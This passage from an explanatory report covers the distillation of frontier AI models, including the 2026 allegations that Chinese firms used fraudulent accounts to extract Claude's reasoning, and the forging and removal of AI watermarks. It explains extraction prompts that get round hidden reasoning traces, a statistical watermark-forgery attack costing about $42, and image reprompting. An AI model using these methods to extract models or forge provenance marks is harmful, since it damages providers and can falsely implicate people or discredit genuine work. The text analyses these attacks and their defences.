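The rival then sends the prompts to the teacher, stores the answers, and filters out duplicates, refusals and mistakes. In mathematics and programming, the rival can automate much of the filtering by checking the final number or running the code. Finally, the rival trains the student on the answers that remain.

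The student learns by predicting the next word, as GPT-2 did, except that the text is now the teacher's. If $x$ is a prompt and $y_1, \dots, y_n$ are the words of the teacher's answer, the student's loss is

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \ln q(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}),$$

where $q$ is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next word. Training adjusts the student's weights to make $L$ smaller. If the student gives the words of a three-word answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.8, the loss is about 3.2. Most of that comes from the second word, which the student would rarely have chosen by itself.

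Before distillation, the student has usually learned language and a lot of general knowledge from a much larger amount of ordinary text. The rival has to pay for that earlier training or start from an *open-weight model*, whose developer has published the weights.

A rival can also use the teacher to grade the student's answers. In *reinforcement learning*, the student attempts a task many times, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. The rival needs tasks and scores for this, but not example answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes accounts that had Claude, Anthropic's model, grade answers against a set of criteria, apparently for this purpose.

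### Why reasoning is worth more than answers

Since late 2024, developers have sold *reasoning models*, which write out their working before they answer. This working, known as a *reasoning trace* or chain of thought, is usually better training material than the answer alone.

Suppose the question is 17 × 24. A student model trained only on the answer, 408, has one number to predict and may memorise it. A reasoning trace might show that 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, then add them. A student trained on the trace must predict every step, and it can use the same steps for 17 × 23. The sum in the formula then has more terms, many of which depend on the method.

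There is some experimental support for the idea that written-out steps help a student model mainly with problems that take several steps. In *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried six distillation methods, each training an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters on 1,000 answers from one with 70 billion. One method used the teacher's complete answers, and another used only the answer text that it extracted from them. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the student trained on complete answers got 85% right and the other got 77%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, the first got 59% and the second 63%. These results roughly fit the idea, but the two methods also worded their prompts differently, so this isn't a clean comparison.

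### The imitation debate of 2023

In early 2023 several groups trained small open-weight models on answers from OpenAI's systems. These models included Stanford University's Alpaca and another called Vicuna, whose developers claimed it had 90% of the quality of ChatGPT and Google's chatbot Bard. Many people in the technology industry concluded that companies with closed models would soon have no advantage.

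Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested that conclusion in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They collected ChatGPT conversations that users had posted on a sharing website or in public chat channels, and added an existing research collection. This gave them a large, varied dataset for free, without sending OpenAI any queries. They used it to train models with 1.5, 7 and 13 billion parameters, varying the amount of data up to 150 million tokens.

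About 70 crowd workers then compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which, and rated about 70% of the students' answers as equal or better. The researchers were surprised by how good the answers looked, so they also ran standard tests of general knowledge, factual recall and programming. The students did no better on these tests than the models they had started from, and sometimes did worse. Training on more of ChatGPT's conversations didn't help, but starting from a larger base model did.

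The student models had learned ChatGPT's confident tone and tidy structure. When asked to compare two machine-learning algorithms, one student model gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT had, but its answer was completely wrong while ChatGPT's was mostly correct. Crowd workers who didn't know the subject could easily miss the errors. The researchers had also left programming questions out of the human comparison because the workers couldn't judge them reliably, which removed one area where the gap might have been obvious.

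Copying a single skill was much easier. The researchers took ten questions and answers about facts from Wikipedia and had ChatGPT write 6,000 more like them. A student model trained on these improved significantly on such questions and quickly approached ChatGPT's accuracy.

Gudibande and colleagues concluded that "with current methods", closing the general gap would take either an unwieldy amount of data or a better base model. Their experiments support this conclusion well for imitators with small models and free data. However, a large AI company can afford both a better base model and a huge amount of data, so the study was never good evidence that such a company couldn't copy a frontier model. The phrase "false promise" in the title suggests a broader claim.

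### Reasoning models and small datasets

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model whose quality and low cost surprised many people. DeepSeek had quoted a training cost of $5.6 million in its technical report on V3, an earlier model. OpenAI soon accused the company of distillation, according to Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026). Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* reports that OpenAI said it and Microsoft had been banning accounts they suspected of distilling its models, and that it had investigated DeepSeek, among other companies.

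Researchers were also finding that a student model might need surprisingly few examples of reasoning. *s1* (2025) collected 59,000 examples, selected 1,000 for training, and tested how much their quantity, diversity and difficulty mattered.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the 2023 results. A base model trained on a lot of mathematics may already contain most of the knowledge it needs, and a thousand good traces may be enough to train it to work through a problem step by step. That would be closer to copying one skill than to copying all of ChatGPT's knowledge. The same traces would probably improve a weaker base model much less.

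If this explanation is right, the number of answers a rival collects is a poor measure of how much it gains, because a thousand well-chosen traces could help it more than a million casual conversations.

### The allegations of 2026

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which Anthropic doesn't sell in China. It attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of the total by Anthropic's count, although it was the company OpenAI had accused a year earlier.

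Anthropic said the accounts focused on Claude's strongest skills, mainly programming, using software tools, and reasoning. In some prompts, DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. In others, it asked for uncontroversial versions of politically sensitive questions, probably to train its own models to avoid topics that China censors.

MiniMax's campaign was still running when Anthropic discovered it. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Given how quickly it switched, MiniMax presumably has an automated system for collecting answers and considers the newest model's answers much more valuable than the previous model's.

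NDTV's *Anthropic Accuses 3 Chinese Companies Of Mass AI Data Harvesting* reports that OpenAI made a similar complaint that month in a memo to the House Select Committee on China, alleging that Chinese companies had extracted extensive data from ChatGPT.

Anthropic's later figures were much larger. In June it accused operators affiliated with the technology company Alibaba of conducting 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. On 10 September it published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. By then it attributed more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses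 de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reports a new figure for DeepSeek of more than 12 million exchanges in two weeks.

| Company accused | Period | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Before 23 February 2026 | Over 150,000 | Part of about 24,000 |
| Moonshot AI | Before 23 February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | Hundreds |
| MiniMax | Before 23 February 2026 | Over 13 million | Part of about 24,000 |
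| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June 2026 | 28.8 million | Over 25,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12 million | Not stated |

The two figures for Alibaba cover overlapping periods, so adding them could count some exchanges twice. Usage per account also differed greatly. In the June figures, the average account had about 26 exchanges a day, which is normal for a busy customer. In the September figures, traffic across 3,500 accounts peaked at nearly three million exchanges a day, an average of about 850 per account, or one every 100 seconds around the clock. Anthropic attributed all this traffic to a single coordinated effort because, it said, the accounts all used the same fixed prompt to extract Claude's reasoning.

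By a rough calculation, this would be cheap. If each exchange produced 1,000 tokens, 151 million exchanges would yield about 150 billion tokens, a thousand times the size of the largest dataset Gudibande and colleagues used. Exame cites a price of $50 per million output tokens for Fable, one of Anthropic's most expensive models. At that price, the answers would cost about $7.5 million, roughly a tenth of the reported cost of training GPT-4. Longer answers would cost more, while cheaper models and shared subscriptions would cost less.

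### The government advisory and its dates

The US government made its own accusation on 8 September in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), by the NSA, CISA (the federal cybersecurity agency) and the FBI. The agencies say that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They describe distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy and "not merely a supplement". They also call DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of acquiring data through distillation.

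The agencies give unusually specific lists of which models each company copied, but the list for DeepSeek conflicts with R1's release date. They say that the company used 12 American models to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, when only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps the model listed as "GPT-4 Mini" were available of those 12, so it can't have used the other nine to train the original R1.

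DeepSeek updated both R1 and V3 during 2025, so the agencies may have meant later versions. That could explain why they list Claude 3.7, which Anthropic released in February 2025, but not why they list GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September, after the period the agencies give. Either the period is wrong or the agencies merged findings about different versions. DeepSeek could still have used GPT-4o for the original R1 and newer models for later versions, but the mistake makes the list poor evidence about how DeepSeek built the original R1, the model that caused so much surprise.

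The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI published as an open-weight model. Moonshot could download it and train on its answers without a fraudulent account, so the model's presence on the list isn't evidence of unauthorised access.

Other parts of the advisory fit better with what Anthropic reported. The agencies say that Moonshot extracted a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. Anthropic says that one case of distillation involved its Fable or Mythos models and that it found no other misuse of them. The agencies may have got some of their information from Anthropic, so this agreement is weaker evidence than two independent reports would be.

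### What the exchanges could have taught

Anthropic's evidence about who sent the prompts is fairly detailed. Anthropic says it traced some accounts to particular researchers at DeepSeek, matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and compared the timing of MiniMax's requests with that company's published product plans. Other companies had seen some of the same activity on their own services. Outsiders can't inspect the underlying records, but a careless false accusation against large companies in public would be risky for Anthropic.

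There is much less evidence about what the rivals gained. If each exchange averaged 1,000 tokens, the 150,000 exchanges attributed to DeepSeek in February would total 150 million tokens. That is the size of the largest dataset in the 2023 study, which failed to improve the student models' general ability. But it is also 150 times the number of examples selected for *s1*. DeepSeek also had a far better base model than the 2023 researchers, and was allegedly collecting reasoning rather than casual conversation. The exchanges could have been nearly worthless or very useful, depending on which comparison is closer.

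Anthropic alleges that some of the exchanges in the September figures were live customer conversations that Moonshot and DeepSeek sent to Claude. According to Exame, Moonshot then showed Claude's answers to customers who thought they were talking to its Kimi model. The Straits Times reports that the companies also used the answers as training data. Real conversations are useful for training because they show what customers want, but serving customers this way generates a lot of traffic whether or not the company's own model learns much from it.

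The number of answers may not matter much either. Liu and colleagues repeated four of their attacks with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries. Going from 100 to 10,000 queries left the student about as capable with the simplest method, slightly better with another, and worse with the other two. The students were small and had already learned to follow instructions, so they may have had little left to gain from ordinary questions. The result may not hold for a frontier developer that chooses its prompts carefully.

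The most convincing test would be to train the same model with and without the American models' answers and compare the results. Only the accused companies could easily do this, and they have no reason to publish the result. Without such a test, the published exchange counts are not enough to support the claim that distillation is the core of their strategy. The claim is still plausible, because companies don't usually go to this much trouble for data they consider useless.

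### Denials and interests

China has rejected the accusations and promised "countermeasures" if the United States uses the accusations as a pretext to hold back Chinese AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the September allegations.

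Anthropic also has an interest in how people interpret the exchanges. Semafor notes that the company has consistently favoured export restrictions to slow China's progress in AI. In its February post, Anthropic argued that people wrongly take rapid Chinese progress as evidence that these restrictions don't work, when the progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. That argument would be much weaker if Chinese companies had achieved most of that progress through their own research. This is a reason to treat Anthropic's estimate of how much the exchanges helped those companies with more caution than its count of the exchanges, which comes from its own records.

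American developers have trained on competitors' outputs too. Engadget reports that, according to OpenAI, Elon Musk admitted in court to using OpenAI's output to train models at his company xAI. Tom's Hardware cites a South China Morning Post report that the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, among other models, to generate early training data for its own model, Inkling. Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model, so Thinking Machines didn't need fraudulent accounts to use it. Both cases suggest that distillation is useful even to companies with plenty of money and talent.

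Anthropic's other objection is that distilled models are unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop Claude from helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks. This is plausible because a student model learns from the answers in its training data, and a rival who filters out refusals removes the examples from which the student could learn to refuse. The rival could still add safeguards of its own.

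### Hiding the reasoning and finding the accounts

The most direct defence is to hide the reasoning trace and show customers only the answer or a summary. Rival developers can reportedly get around this with prompts that make the model write out its reasoning, as DeepSeek and Alibaba allegedly did. This reasoning may differ from the hidden trace, but a student model can probably still learn from it if the steps are sound.

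Providers also look for suspicious accounts. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), the agencies recommend checking for accounts that run all day without human pauses, new subscriptions that reach their limits almost immediately, and groups of accounts that behave alike. Anthropic has built classifiers to detect attempts to extract reasoning, and has tightened its checks on the educational, research and start-up accounts that fraudsters most often exploited.

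Distillation is hard to detect because a single request can look harmless. In February Anthropic published an approximate example that asks for data analysis with complete supporting reasoning. An honest customer might well want the same thing, so the request becomes suspicious only when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations. The companies that resell access to Claude also mix this traffic with requests from unrelated customers. One such network had more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, so banning a few achieved little.

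Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) reports early evidence that the company's new methods reduced the amount of data distillers collected by around 90 to 99%. This is a large improvement if it lasts, but Anthropic measured it itself, and distillers have had little time to adapt.

It also measures the data a rival collects rather than the ability its model gains. A 90% reduction would leave about 15 million of the 151 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba, nearly as many as Anthropic attributed to all three companies in February. A 99% reduction would leave 1.5 million, ten times the number attributed to DeepSeek in February. If a thousand good traces are enough for some purposes, even a 99% reduction might not stop a rival who selects them well. The reduction would hurt a rival much more if it needed hundreds of different skills, with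 thousands of examples for each.

The defences harm some honest customers. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) reports a false-positive rate below 0.1%, and that Anthropic can block legitimate requests and still charge for them. At a rate of 0.1%, the classifiers would wrongly flag 10,000 of every ten million honest requests. Anthropic could reduce that number by making the classifiers less sensitive, but they would then miss more distillation.

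### Altering the answers

A provider that suspects an account of distillation can also give it answers that are less useful for training. According to Help Net Security, the agencies recommend methods such as limiting the depth of the reasoning, reaching correct conclusions in different ways, and making the style inconsistent. They also suggest sending suspected distillers to a weaker model without telling them.

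Giving suspected distillers worse answers is more effective when done secretly, because a rival who notices a block can switch accounts, while one who doesn't notice the worse answers may waste weeks training on them. But a wrongly suspected customer may also unknowingly rely on these answers, and pay full price for them. The secrecy may not last, since the agencies say that distillers already check answer quality for signs of such defences.

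Liu and colleagues tested three ways of altering a teacher model's answers so that a student model learns less from them. The teacher had 72 billion parameters and the student had 7 billion, and each attack collected 1,000 answers. One method, ADS, clearly weakened an attack that expands its questions with templates and follow-ups, but it had little effect on two others, including the simplest, which only trains on the teacher's answers. DOGe had similarly mixed results. Trace Rewriting worked more consistently but reduced the students' performance only modestly.

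Two of the benchmark's query detectors recognised the attack that used follow-up questions, but they could hardly distinguish the simplest attack from ordinary use, because its questions came from existing public collections and looked natural. The easiest attack to carry out was therefore also one of the hardest to detect or disrupt. These detectors examine only the questions, whereas a provider can also use payment details, timing and links between accounts, which were important in Anthropic's investigations.

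Other defences aim to prove afterwards that a student learned from a particular teacher. Three methods in the benchmark hide a statistical signal in the teacher's answers and look for it in the finished student, but students didn't consistently inherit the signal. Rewriting the answers before training weakened one signal, though it also produced students that resembled the teacher much less. A fourth method, DuFFin, compares the suspected copy's answers to test questions with the teacher's. It didn't reliably rank real students above unrelated models, so a provider that relied on it could accuse an innocent competitor.

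The benchmark is useful because it tests all these defences under matched conditions, but its attacks are tiny compared with the alleged campaigns. A defence that fails against 1,000 natural-looking questions might still catch someone who sends 150 million. A large company might also get past a defence that worked in the benchmark, because it has the resources to adapt in ways the benchmark didn't test.

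These account checks can't stop a rival who never contacts the provider. Tom's Hardware reports that foreign developers have been buying logs of other people's conversations, held through legitimate accounts. Gudibande and colleagues also collected their data from third parties in 2023, for free. The provider sees only real customers asking their own questions, so it has nobody to ban. It can still make the logs less valuable by hiding the model's reasoning from everyone, but then customers can't check that reasoning either.

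The answers that rivals have stored from a model lose much of their value when a better model appears. MiniMax switched to Anthropic's new model within a day, which suggests that rivals hurry for this reason. A defence that only slows them down for a few months could therefore protect most of a model's commercial advantage.

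## Forging the watermark in AI-generated content

A company that hides a watermark in its model's output assumes that nobody without the secret key can produce text or images that its detector attributes to the model. A forger can do so without the key, using any model, even a weak one. A rival who trains a model on watermarked answers may also copy the watermark, and the new model's text will then seem to come from the original.

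### How a text watermark works

A language model chooses each word partly at random from several plausible candidates. In *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) hid a signal in these choices. Before each word, a function combines the previous word with a secret key and marks a share $\gamma$ of the vocabulary as favoured. The model then adds a fixed amount to the score of every favoured word, so it tends to pick one when several words would fit about equally well. Predictable text carries little of the signal because the addition hardly matters when one word's score is far ahead, as with "Obama" after "Barack".

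The favoured words change at every step, so readers notice nothing. The detector uses the key to work out which words the function favoured at each position. If $G$ of the text's $T$ words are favoured, it computes

$$z = \frac{G - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}.$$

A writer who doesn't know the rule will use about $\gamma T$ favoured words, and the denominator is the standard deviation of that number. For a text of 200 words with $\gamma = 0.25$, the expected number is 50 and the standard deviation is 6.1. If the detector counts 90 favoured words, $z$ is about 6.5. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggested a threshold of 4, which about three in 100,000 unmarked texts should exceed by chance. With $\gamma = 0.25$ and a moderate addition to the scores, 99.4% of their model's marked texts exceeded this threshold.

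That false-positive rate is approximate. *Flip, Don't Shuffle* (2026) compared the $z$ values of 4,000 unmarked texts with the normal curve that the calculation assumes, and found gaps of 5 to 7 percentage points between the cumulative distributions. Repetition is one reason for caution. If "Obama" happens to be favoured after "Barack", a human-written biography of him could contain dozens of favoured words because of that one coincidence. Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore recommend counting each repeated phrase only once.

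For forgery, it matters more that the calculation applies only to writers who don't know the rule. A $z$ of 6.5 practically rules out coincidence, but it is no evidence against forgery by someone who has learned which words the function favours.

### What learning the rule seemed to require

Kirchenbauer and colleagues knew that an attacker could learn the rule by recording which words tend to follow which. If the function uses the previous $h$ words and the vocabulary has $V$ words, an attacker has to submit about $V^{1+h}$ words to the detector to learn every list of favoured words. With a vocabulary of 50,000, that is 2.5 billion words for $h = 1$, which they thought conceivable. For $h = 3$, it is about $6 \times 10^{18}$ words, which is infeasible.

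A larger $h$ also makes the watermark easier to remove, because changing one word scrambles the lists for the next $h$ positions. The group therefore suggested an $h$ of 2 or 3 for the simple rule. A later version, SelfHash, looks at the three previous words and the candidate word itself. A formula picks one of these four, and that word and the candidate together determine the list. Researchers came to regard SelfHash as the best of these schemes and thought it safe from forgery.

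The figure of $6 \times 10^{18}$ is for copying the rule exactly, but a forger needs much less. In the example above, a text passes with 75 favoured words out of 200, so the forger only has to raise the share of favoured words from 25% to 37.5%.

### A forgery for $42

A year later, Jovanović, Staab and Vechev forged watermarks from all the main schemes of this kind, including SelfHash (*Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*, 2024). They assumed an attacker who knows the scheme but not the key and sees only the complete answers that any customer receives. This attacker has no access to the detector or to unmarked answers from the same model, but can run a small open-weight model.

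The attack compares marked text with ordinary text. If "grey" follows a certain phrase in 6% of marked answers but only 2% of ordinary ones, the function probably favours "grey" there. After collecting enough comparisons, the forger has the small model write whatever text is wanted and nudges it towards the words that seem favoured. The forger pays for the queries once and can then produce any number of forgeries.

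Most sequences of three words are too rare to give reliable percentages. But a single word determines much of SelfHash's choice, so a forger can learn a lot from statistics on single words. When the researchers left those statistics out, their success rate fell from around 80% to below 50%. SelfHash's formula was supposed to make the watermark hard to remove without making it easy to forge, but it helped the forger.

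The researchers collected 30,000 answers, which would have cost $42 at ChatGPT's prices in January 2024. About 10,000 answers, or $14 worth, worked nearly as well. They set the detector to mistake one ordinary text in 1,000 for watermarked text, and counted a forgery as successful only if it passed the detector and GPT-4 rated its quality at least 6.5 out of 10. The table gives the range of success rates when the forger used Mistral-7B against two watermarked Llama models, on writing tasks and harmful requests.

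| Scheme | What determines the favoured words, besides the key | Successful forgeries |
|---|---|---|
| KGW-Hard | The previous word (the model never uses other words) | 89–97% |
| KGW-Soft | The previous word | 82–96% |
| SelfHash | The candidate word and one of four words | 81–87% |
| Unigram | Nothing | 79–85% |
| KGW2-Sum | The three previous words together | 54–77% |

KGW2-Sum resisted forgery best, probably because statistics on single words reveal little about a rule that depends on three words at once. Forgeries written by another small model succeeded against it only 22 to 43% of the time. But a forger with access to the detector can discard the failures. At 22% per attempt, five independent attempts have a 71% chance of producing at least one success. KGW2-Sum was also by far the easiest watermark to remove. An ordinary paraphrasing program erased it in 71 to 92% of long texts,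 compared with at most 3% for SelfHash.

Jovanović and colleagues tested models they had watermarked themselves, since they knew of no company using a text watermark. The $42 is therefore an estimate for a hypothetical service. Even so, the belief that SelfHash was safe from forgery seems to have been wrong from the start, because the attack needed only an account, a free model and extensive counting.

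### Using several keys

Kirchenbauer and colleagues had already proposed a stronger version, in which the provider has several keys and picks one at random for each answer. If half the keys favour any given word, the word's average frequency over many answers doesn't change, so the forger learns nothing from the comparison.

Extra keys make detection only slightly harder. The detector has to test for each key and raise its threshold to offset the added chance of a false alarm. With four keys, a threshold of 4 rises to about 4.3, so a 200-word text needs two more favoured words to be flagged.

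But in tests by Jovanović and colleagues, using three keys made almost no difference. The forger still succeeded 78 to 81% of the time from the same 30,000 answers. Four keys reduced this to 68 to 73%. The researchers suspect that the traces of different keys mostly show up in different phrases, so the traces don't cancel out. The experiment is weak evidence about large pools of keys, which might work better. However, the researchers also cite another group's finding that changing keys with every answer generally makes a watermark easier to remove, because the answers together reveal the model's ordinary word frequencies.

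### SynthID and Claude's watermark

Companies adopted a different text watermark, Google DeepMind's SynthID. Google DeepMind (2024) added it to text in the Gemini app in May 2024, and Claude's watermark is a version of it, according to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026). When a model could equally well write "overcast" or "grey", a random number normally decides. SynthID calculates that number from the key and the last few words, without adding anything to the scores of favoured words. The detector checks whether the text fits the numbers that the key would have produced.

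On average over all possible keys, each word appears as often as it would without the watermark. Jovanović and colleagues thought this might protect such schemes, since their own attack looks for changes in frequency. But they also saw that a provider can't average over all possible keys. If it keeps one key, the same few words always lead to the same random number, and a forger can learn that pattern.

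Seven months after SynthID's launch in Gemini, *Probing Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text Watermark* (Jovanović, Gloaguen and Vechev, 2024) still described the watermark's behaviour under attack as "largely unexplored", so the lack of known forgeries then was poor evidence of security. In February 2025, *Breaking Distortion-free Watermarks in Large Language Models* (2025) presented a way to estimate the secret key of a related scheme from a few samples of marked text. *DITTO* (2025) followed in October with an attack based on distillation, in which the student model learns the watermark along with everything else. The attack worked well against both SynthID and a scheme that favours certain words, and the forger could strengthen the false mark without clearly harming the text.

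A forger may not need many samples. *RLSpoofer* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a model to forge watermarks from about 100 pairs of texts, without access to the detector or the details of the scheme. A provider might notice someone who requests 30,000 answers, but 100 requests in a day would be normal for a busy customer.

These results are a strong reason to doubt that SynthID's design alone prevents forgery, but they don't prove that anyone can forge the watermark on Claude or Gemini. The providers choose their own keys and settings, and Liu and colleagues found in their benchmark that distilled models didn't consistently inherit hidden signals. Google has published SynthID's method for text, which makes it easier for both forgers and defenders to study.

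Anthropic also limits who can use its detector. Regulators, police, journalists, researchers, schools and some companies can apply for access, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. Most forgers therefore can't test a forgery before using it. This restriction would help most if forgeries often failed, but the published attacks mostly succeed without a detector.

Removing a watermark takes different abilities from forging one, because an adversary can remove it by disturbing the pattern without learning it. *Robustness Assessment and Enhancement of Text Watermarking for Google’s SynthID* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that paraphrasing a text, or translating it into another language and back, can greatly weaken SynthID's watermark. *MarkNull* (2026) reports successfully removing SynthID's image watermark in a test on 20 pictures.

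### Forging from a single image

*SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel et al., 2025) reports that Google had marked more than ten billion images and video frames with SynthID by October 2025. OpenAI has since adopted SynthID for images too, according to Android Authority's *Anthropic reveals how Claude secretly watermarks AI-written text* (2026). Anyone can find images with a popular watermark online without querying the model that made them.

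Some schemes hide the mark in the random noise from which an image generator starts. Two of them, Tree-Ring and Gaussian Shading, reuse a fixed pattern, so a forger can average many marked images until their contents blur together and only the pattern stands out. Other attacks need just one marked image. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025), a survey, describes a *reprompting* attack, which produces a new picture that inherits the marked picture's watermark. This works because the mark is in the starting noise and doesn't depend on what the picture shows.

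Other attacks don't require the forger to know the scheme. *Optimization-Free Universal Watermark Forgery with Regenerative Diffusion Models* (Zhu, Li and Yang, 2025) transferred watermarks by running pictures through an existing image generator. It tested 24 combinations of model, data and watermark, and in the best cases the detector accepted every forgery. *Transferable Black-Box One-Shot Forging of Watermarks via Image Preference Models* (2025) describes a program that learns what a watermark looks like from artificially altered pictures without real watermarks. It can then copy a watermark from a single watermarked image to another picture. This approach also suits watermarks that adapt to each image's content, which other attacks often fail to forge.

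### What the proofs assume

Cryptographers have designed watermarks with mathematical proofs of security, and the value of each proof depends on what it assumes about the attacker. In the usual definition of an *undetectable* watermark, an attacker sends questions to a model and tries to tell whether it is watermarked. The watermark is undetectable if no efficient attacker does noticeably better than guessing.

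"Efficient" means that the number of questions and the computing time can grow no faster than a fixed power of the key's length. The attacker can therefore ask many questions, basing each on earlier answers, but can't try every key. The proof also assumes that some mathematical problem, such as reversing a one-way function like the one that protects Galileo's keys, is hard for every such attacker. If someone finds an efficient way to solve that problem, the proof no longer applies.

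An undetectable watermark would defeat the $42 attack, because a forger could find no difference between marked and ordinary text. But an attacker who already has a genuine marked image can reuse its mark without understanding how it works. *Reject and Report* (2026) found that the detector for an undetectable image watermark still accepted up to 46% of reprompting forgeries on a standard set of images.

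*Unforgeability* is a separate property, defined by a different game. The attacker may request as many marked outputs as the same limits on questions and computing allow, and wins by producing a new output that the detector accepts. For an ordinary digital signature, "new" means different in any way. That is too strict for a watermark meant to survive light editing, because every lightly edited text would count as a forgery. The definition therefore has to treat texts close to a genuine one as genuine too.

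But small edits can completely change a text's meaning. Suppose the text with 90 favoured words is a genuine answer about medicines, and someone replaces five words so that it recommends a dangerous dose. With the simplest rule, each replacement can remove at most two favoured words, so at least 80 remain and $z$ is still about 4.9. The detector will attribute the dangerous advice to the model, and the editor didn't need the key or any queries to learn the rule. A proof of unforgeability that allows for light editing doesn't cover this case.

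### Signed records

A signed provenance record avoids this problem because it doesn't have to survive changes to the file. Under the industry standard C2PA, camera makers and AI companies add a signed note to a file's metadata saying where the file came from. Claude adds such a note to the supported image files it creates. An attacker would have to steal the signing key or break the signature scheme to forge one, which is far harder than estimating word frequencies, at least until a large quantum computer exists.

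But a signed note is easy to remove. Taking a screenshot or saving the file in another format can be enough, so a missing note is weak evidence of the content's origin. Plain text copied from a chat window has no metadata. A watermark is therefore still useful where a signed note can't stay with the content, but in those cases there is no better way to expose a forged watermark.

### Recognising a forged mark

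A provider can also look for signs that someone has forged its watermark. In *Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks*, Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) found that forgers who learn a watermark from samples leave statistical traces in their texts, and developed tests that reliably detected these traces for every learning-based method they tried. The traces probably arise because a forger learns the watermarking rule well for common phrases and badly for rare ones. A forger who knows about the tests may find ways to adapt. The tests also don't address someone who edits a few words of a genuine answer, because nearly all of the watermark in the edited text is genuine.

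*Reject and Report* proposes an image watermark that would remain recognisable in a failed forgery. With the undetectable scheme above, a forgery that the detector rejects looks like any other unmarked picture. The owner therefore never learns of the attack and has no reason to change keys or warn the websites where the pictures appear.

### The marking duty and people wrongly named

Watermarks are becoming common because the European Union now requires AI providers to mark what their systems generate. The requirement took effect on 2 August 2026, as Hamit (2026) reports in *EU rules requiring labels on AI-generated content take effect*, and providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. Providers that don't comply risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky (2026) in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*.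 By the end of July, about 190 companies and organisations had signed a voluntary code of practice on how to comply.

Mondaq's *The EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules Are Now Live* explains that the law requires marking methods to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable where technically feasible. "Robust" plainly favours marks that are hard to remove, but the law requires resistance to forgery only if "reliable" includes it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the code's drafters discussed a minimum text length with the major providers and settled on 200 tokens, or about 150 words. A forger can therefore write a short text that is still long enough for a detector to judge.

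A company whose watermark is forged could be blamed for text its model never wrote. In experiments by Jovanović and colleagues, one watermarked model refused every harmful request. The forger's small model refused only 4% of them, and 87% of its attempts to forge the watermarked model's mark on harmful text succeeded. The company could reply that its model would have refused, but sceptics would point out that people sometimes trick models into answering.

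A private person is most at risk when the watermark includes a customer number, as some schemes allow. A forger could then make a fake image or threatening message seem to come from a particular customer's account. Zhu and colleagues reported that up to 100% of their forged images were attributed to the user they had chosen. Anthropic says that Claude's watermark contains no information about the user, so a forged one could implicate Anthropic but not a particular customer.

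Forgers can also discredit genuine work. Somebody who puts an AI watermark on an authentic photograph of a crime gives the culprit an excuse to call it fake. Jovanović and colleagues were able to add a watermark to existing human text in at least 74% of cases by having a program paraphrase it. A student falsely accused of using AI on the basis of such a watermark could respond by producing the original draft, but only if they had kept it.

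Even a genuine watermark can mislead. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press officers who use Claude to tidy or translate their own press releases could give them an AI signature. Anthropic replies that light proofreading usually changes too few words to register, but agrees that a translation carries the full watermark. Its support page calls a detected mark "not fully conclusive" because, for example, people may have used Claude to edit their own writing, or someone may have changed the text afterwards. The page doesn't mention forgery. A school that qualifies to use the detector could take a positive result as proof that a student cheated, and the student, who has no right to use the detector, couldn't check it.

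## Theft of model weights and the RAND attacker classes

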